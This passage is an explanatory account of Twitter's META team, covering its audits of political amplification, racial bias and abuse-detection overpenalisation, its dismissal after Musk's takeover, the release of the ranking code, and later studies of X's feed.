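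The META team was behind the partnership, according to OpenMined's *Announcing our partnership with Twitter to advance algorithmic transparency*. The first step was to develop a way of replicating the political study on artificial data, and Twitter hoped to provide the real data later. Beers and Toner (2025) pointed out in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* that companies had so far kept the right to refuse any question, which limits the method's use as a check on a reluctant company.

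OpenMined's *Syft featured in Guide on PETs in Official Statistics* describes how the project became international. In September 2022, Twitter joined Microsoft, New Zealand and the United States in an initiative to fund OpenMined's tools as part of the Christchurch Call against extremist content online. Less than two months later, Twitter dismissed almost the entire META team.

By the end of the initiative's first phase in November 2023, four outside researchers had studied data from LinkedIn and the French video site Dailymotion, according to *OpenMined*, a case study published by the UK government. OpenMined's *New Research Shows Promise for Safe, Secure & Private Auditing* also describes audits only at those two companies. Beers and Toner mentioned a similar collaboration with Twitter but gave no results. The plan to let outsiders repeat the political study on Twitter's real data was apparently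 never carried out.

Other kinds of outside research also became harder. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) notes that Twitter no longer offers the data access that made many earlier audits possible.

### Later studies of X's feed

Researchers have since studied the feed of X, formerly Twitter, without the company's help. The two main studies are *Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (Ye, Luceri and Ferrara, 2024) and *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026). Both found signs of a rightward tilt, but neither measured the same thing as the 2021 study.

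| Study | Period | What the researchers compared | What they measured |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Huszár and colleagues | April to August 2020 | Ranked and newest-first timelines of different users | Number of people each party reached |
| Gauthier and colleagues | July to September 2023 | Ranked and newest-first feeds of real users | Share of posts from each side, and users' opinions |
| Ye and colleagues | October to November 2024 | Ranked feeds of artificial accounts | Exposure to accounts that the user did not follow |

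Ye and colleagues created 120 artificial accounts and collected 9.79 million tweets from their feeds around the 2024 US presidential election. Thirty accounts followed left-leaning news outlets and Democrats, thirty followed right-leaning outlets and Republicans, thirty followed a balanced mix, and thirty followed nobody. The accounts never liked or replied to any tweets.

The accounts that followed nobody, like those of new users, saw more from right-leaning authors than from left-leaning ones. Among the 20 authors they saw most, right-leaning ones received 30% of the exposure and left-leaning ones 13%. Among the top 100, the shares were 31% and 21%. A newest-first feed would have been empty for these accounts, so these results could not be compared with an unranked feed. The gap might partly reflect how popular right-leaning authors had become on X.

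Accounts that followed one side mostly received recommendations from that side. Ye and colleagues measured this by adapting the amplification ratio from the 2021 study, which had compared ranked feeds with newest-first feeds, to compare partisan accounts with balanced ones. Authors who gained exposure in left-leaning feeds gained 37% on average, and those who gained exposure in right-leaning feeds gained 30%. These figures measure how closely recommendations matched a user's politics, so they can't be compared with the 2021 ratios.

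Gauthier and colleagues came closer to the original comparison. They randomly assigned active US users to the ranked or newest-first feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 completed the study. Several hundred participants also ran a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each of their feeds. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the ranked feeds and 14.6% of the newest-first feeds, while liberal posts made up 33.0% and 32.0%. Ranking therefore favoured conservative posts, although the ranked feeds still contained almost twice as many liberal ones.

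Those figures are shares of posts, but the 2021 study counted people reached. If the extra conservative posts went only to people who already saw some, the conservative share would rise without any more people being reached. The studies therefore can't show whether the tilt grew after Musk bought the company.

Gauthier and colleagues also tested whether the feed changed people's opinions, which the 2021 study had not attempted. About a quarter of participants had been using the newest-first feed. Among them, 25% of those who were switched to the ranked feed thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed. An index of all the questions about policy and current events moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Party allegiance and hostility towards the other party did not change.

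Philine Widmer, one of the researchers, told PsyPost that these effects were small by the usual standards but had appeared after only seven weeks (*X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right*, 2026).

Moving people from the ranked feed to the newest-first feed had no comparable effect. Gauthier and colleagues suggested that the ranked feed had led users to follow conservative activists, whose posts they kept seeing after the switch. Participants newly moved to the ranked feed did become more likely to follow such accounts, which supports the first part of this explanation. But the researchers could not rule out that people who had chosen the newest-first feed themselves reacted differently.

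## The sale of Twitter, the dismissals and what team members said

On 24 March 2022, while he was buying Twitter shares, Elon Musk tweeted that the company's algorithm should be open source, meaning anyone could read its code (tweet reproduced in Fortune, 2023). He offered to buy the whole company on 14 April and signed a deal on 25 April. In July he tried to withdraw, and Twitter sued him. He completed the purchase on 27 October.

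Musk thought Twitter's algorithms gave the company great power over what people saw and received far too little scrutiny. Carpenter (2022), in *Why open sourcing social media algorithms is a useless sound bite*, accepted that general complaint but not Musk's remedy of open sourcing the algorithms. The META team had been working on the same problem inside the company.

The pending sale restricted that work. Shortly before the layoffs, Chowdhury told Wired, "We were told, in no uncertain terms, not to rock the boat," according to Tangermann's *After Saying He Wanted an Open Algorithm*. The sale disrupted other research at Twitter too. An article republished by the Social Science Research Council (2022) drew on interviews and 70 pages of internal documents to describe turmoil among researchers under the company's head of design.

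By autumn the META team was hurrying to publish its internal studies because its members feared that Musk would cut the team. Six former Twitter employees told Wired about the rush, Business Insider reported. One of them, who asked not to be named for fear of retribution, said, "We knew the runway would shut down when the Elon jumbo jet landed."

### The papers of 2022

Twitter did not normally record its users' race, so the team could not compare groups of users the way it had compared celebrity photos. In three papers from 2022, the team tried different ways around this problem.

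In *Measuring Disparate Outcomes of Content Recommendation Algorithms with Distributional Inequality Metrics*, Lazovich, Belli and colleagues (2022) applied economists' measures of income inequality to Twitter, without considering group identity. They counted the views, likes, replies and other responses to tweets that more than 100 million authors posted in August 2021. For every kind of response, the top 1% of authors received more than 70% of the total. Of the seven measures they tried, they rated the share received by the top authors highest, partly because people without training can understand it.

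Attention was more unequal when Twitter recommended tweets from accounts the reader did not follow, especially among authors with few followers. Readers may see tweets liked by people they follow, so each new follower also gives an author a chance of reaching that follower's followers. Lazovich and colleagues left it to later work to separate the algorithm's effect from the network's. Their paper came out in February 2022, before Musk's bid, so it was not part of the rush.

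Business Insider reported that the team published a paper on bias in moderation three weeks before the takeover. That description matches *A Keyword Based Approach to Understanding the Overpenalization of Marginalized Groups*, a study of abuse detection by Yee, Schoenauer Sebag and colleagues (2022). Twitter used a model to score English tweets for "marginal abuse", content that came close to breaking its rules. It left high-scoring tweets up but did not recommend them to people who didn't follow the author.

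Yee and colleagues compared the model's decisions with the majority verdict of five human reviewers. They looked for the words that best predicted when the model would wrongly mark a tweet as abusive. These included slurs that the groups they target have reclaimed, words such as "racist" that people use when objecting to abuse, and the words "gay", "muslim" and "black". The method needed no data about who wrote the tweets, but it relied on reviewers who may have had biases.

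The training data was a likely cause. Abusive tweets are rare, so Twitter had collected extra ones, and words like "gay" appeared in abusive tweets more often in the training data than in what a typical user would see. As an experiment, the researchers added about 46,000 randomly chosen tweets containing the affected words and retrained the model.

The researchers measured the effect by calculating the chance that the model would score a random abusive tweet without a given word higher than a random harmless tweet with it. The gap between the best and worst results for individual words shrank from 0.317 to 0.264. But results got worse for some words, which the researchers could not explain, and they called the gains in fairness minimal. The paper came close to reporting the kind of unsuccessful fix that Twitter had promised in April 2021 to publish.

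In April 2021, Twitter also promised to check the Home timeline across racial groups within months, but the results took 19 months to appear. Belli, Yee and colleagues published them in November 2022, after the layoffs, in *County-level Algorithmic Audit of Racial Bias in Twitter's Home Timeline*, which still listed Twitter as their employer. They had probably finished the paper as part of the same rush.

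They matched tens of millions of US users to counties and used census figures for each county's population. To compare authors with different numbers of followers and tweets, they calculated

normalised impressions = impressions / ((1 + tweets) × (1 + followers))

An impression is one showing of a tweet on a ranked timeline. A user with 99 followers who posted 9 tweets and received 500 impressions would score 500 / (10 × 100), or 0.5. The researchers called a user "amplified" if their score was above the US median.

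Counties with a higher percentage of white residents had a slightly lower share of amplified users. When the researchers gave more weight to counties with more Twitter users, the share fell by about 1.5 points for each additional 10 percentage points of white residents. They wrote that the size of the Black population made no significant difference, but their table shows a significant rise of about 0.5 points for each additional 10 points of Black residents (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 0.7).

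On either reading, tweets from counties with more Black residents were no less visible. This is weak evidence about Black users themselves, because the amplified users in such a county could all be white. The researchers also did not adjust for whether a county was urban or rural, which might explain the pattern. They released the county data so that others could extend the analysis.

### The layoffs of 4 November

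On the evening of Thursday 3 November, Twitter emailed its roughly 7,500 employees to say that layoffs were coming and that they should stay at home the next day, Gizmodo reported. It dismissed about half of them.

Chowdhury posted a screenshot that appeared to show she had lost access to her work email. Deitchman wrote that "the team is gone", and Lum wrote, "The entire META team minus one was let go." Lum also wrote that she felt relieved it was over and sad about what the team could still have done.

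Gizmodo found posts from about half a dozen team members who said they had lost their jobs. Business Insider and Popular Science's *Elon Musk is axing entire departments at Twitter* gave much the same account, but they also relied on members' statements, so they add little independent confirmation. The team's name was missing from Twitter's careers page by Friday morning, which does provide some.

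Musk tweeted that he had no choice about the cuts because Twitter was losing more than $4 million a day. The company said in its email to staff that they would put it "on a healthy path". Neither Musk nor the company explained in these statements why Twitter had cut this team in particular. Gizmodo asked whether work on AI accountability would continue and received no immediate reply. That may not mean much, because Popular Science, citing The Washington Post, reported that Twitter's communications team was down to two people.

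Twitter dismissed half its staff, including all but one member of the META team and the entire human rights team. A need to save money can explain the overall cuts, but not why the META team lost nearly everyone. Whoever chose whom to dismiss apparently thought the company could do without this kind of work, either because it cost too much or because they objected to it.

### What former members said

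Chowdhury suspected that ideology played a part. She told Wired that many people saw ethics teams as part of a "woke liberal agenda" when the teams' work was scientific, according to the Berkman Klein Center (2023), a research centre at Harvard where she had become a fellow.

In *I Watched Elon Musk Kill Twitter’s Culture From the Inside*, an essay for The Atlantic, Chowdhury (2023) criticised Dorsey and Agrawal as well as Musk. She described a conflict with the personalisation team that began before Musk arrived, and argued that the law should require outside audits.

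These accounts come from people who had recently lost their jobs. Other former employees were fighting Twitter over severance pay, some in arbitration, a private alternative to court. Prakash (2023), in *An ex-Twitter employee says the company’s mission to make people’s lives better*, reported on one such dispute, which did not involve the META team. In August 2025 the company, by then called X, agreed in principle to settle a separate class action over severance.

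Chowdhury's criticism of Dorsey and Agrawal makes her essay more credible, because both men had supported her bias bounty. The criticism also differs from what she said in June 2021, when she was still a director and spoke warmly of the team's access to senior leaders. The dates of the papers support the former employees' account of a rush to publish. Chowdhury is the main source for the conflict with the personalisation team and the instruction not to rock the boat.

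### Musk's publication of the ranking code

In February 2023 Musk promised to release Twitter's ranking code the following week. Twitter released much of its source code on 31 March, including code for recommending tweets. The release is some evidence that he had not given up on transparency when he dismissed the team.

Musk's "acid test" was that outsiders should be able to work out with reasonable accuracy what Twitter would probably show users, according to BGR's *Making Good On Elon Musk's Promise, Twitter Open Sources Its Recommendation Algorithm* (2023). DW's *Twitter reveals code showing why tweets pop-up* reported that he also promised to publish "literally everything that contributes to showing a tweet" in the coming weeks.

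The release did not pass his test, judging by *Twitter showed us its algorithm*, an analysis by Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. The code doesn't specify how to order tweets, because the models learn that from records of what users did. Twitter could not release those records or the trained models without violating users' privacy, so outsiders could not run the system to find out why it had recommended a particular tweet or which kinds of content it amplified. Twitter also withheld most of the code for training models to detect tweets that broke its rules, saying that people could use it to evade detection.

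Narayanan thought the most important disclosure was the weights Twitter gave to likes, replies and other predicted responses. No major platform had published its formula before. Twitter changed the weights often and stored them separately from the code. A predicted negative response, such as a click on "not interested in this tweet", counted heavily.

The code showed that Twitter multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' tweets by a factor of two to four. Narayanan warned that this did not mean two to four times as many readers, because the effect also depends on how users respond to the tweets and how the system reacts to those responses.

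The weights are directly relevant to the META team's political study, because Williams had said in 2021 that they might be part of the reason ranking helped right-wing parties more. But to test this, researchers would also need the models' predictions for real tweets, and Twitter was making its data harder to obtain. Half of the dozens of projects at New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics relied on Twitter data. One of the center's researchers knew of no university that could or would pay the new price, according to the center's *Twitter's transparency theater*.

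Damon McCoy, a security researcher, warned in NYU Tandon's *Elon Musk’s plan to open source the twitter algorithm won’t solve anything* that publishing the code might help people exploit the system in ways that were hard to detect. Narayanan accepted that this could happen but did not think it justified secrecy, since platforms can detect manipulation and make their systems more resistant to it. He added that doing so would be harder for Twitter after it had lost so many engineers.

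Lum and Lazovich, who had by then left the META team, argued in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *The myth of the algorithm* that "the algorithm" is the whole platform. Search, content moderation and suggestions of accounts to follow all affect what people see. They also affect whom people follow, which is a problem for any study that uses a newest-first feed as its neutral comparison.

Past recommendations might have doubled an account's followers from 500 to 1,000. If the newest-first feed now shows its tweet to 1,000 people and the ranked feed shows it to 900, the platform appears to have reduced the account's audience by 10%, even though the tweet would have reached only 500 people without those recommendations.

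Lum and Lazovich demonstrated the effect in a simulation with 100 accounts. The simulated feed favoured some accounts for 50 rounds, and users sometimes followed accounts they saw. When the researchers then reduced the favouritism to a low level, the favoured accounts appeared less often in the ranked feed than in the newest-first one. Even very strong favouritism produced little measured amplification. Lum and Lazovich still considered the political study the best measurement of amplification on a real platform so far. But its figures leave out any advantage politicians had already gained through earlier recommendations.

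X has since changed its system. *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences*, a 2026 paper on recommendation by language models, cites reports from late 2025 that X was moving to ranking by Grok, the language model made by Musk's company xAI, and had begun to rank the feed of accounts that users follow. X published code for the Grok-based system in January 2026. Code alone reveals less about a system that relies more on a trained model and less on written rules.

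### Later work by former members

Lazovich and Lum continued to study inequality on Twitter. *Reducing Population-level Inequality Can Improve Demographic Group Fairness* (2024) connects their earlier measures, which don't use group identity, with the more common comparisons between demographic groups.

Chowdhury and Williams kept working on bias bounties. In October 2022, shortly before the layoffs, they and other volunteers launched a contest under the name Bias Buccaneers. Entrants had to build models that labelled pictures of people by skin tone, apparent gender and age group. The two women also founded Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that organises public testing of AI systems. In August 2023 it helped run a contest at the DEF CON hacking conference, where more than 2,000 people looked for faults in eight language models. Humane Intelligence has since run bias bounties of its own.
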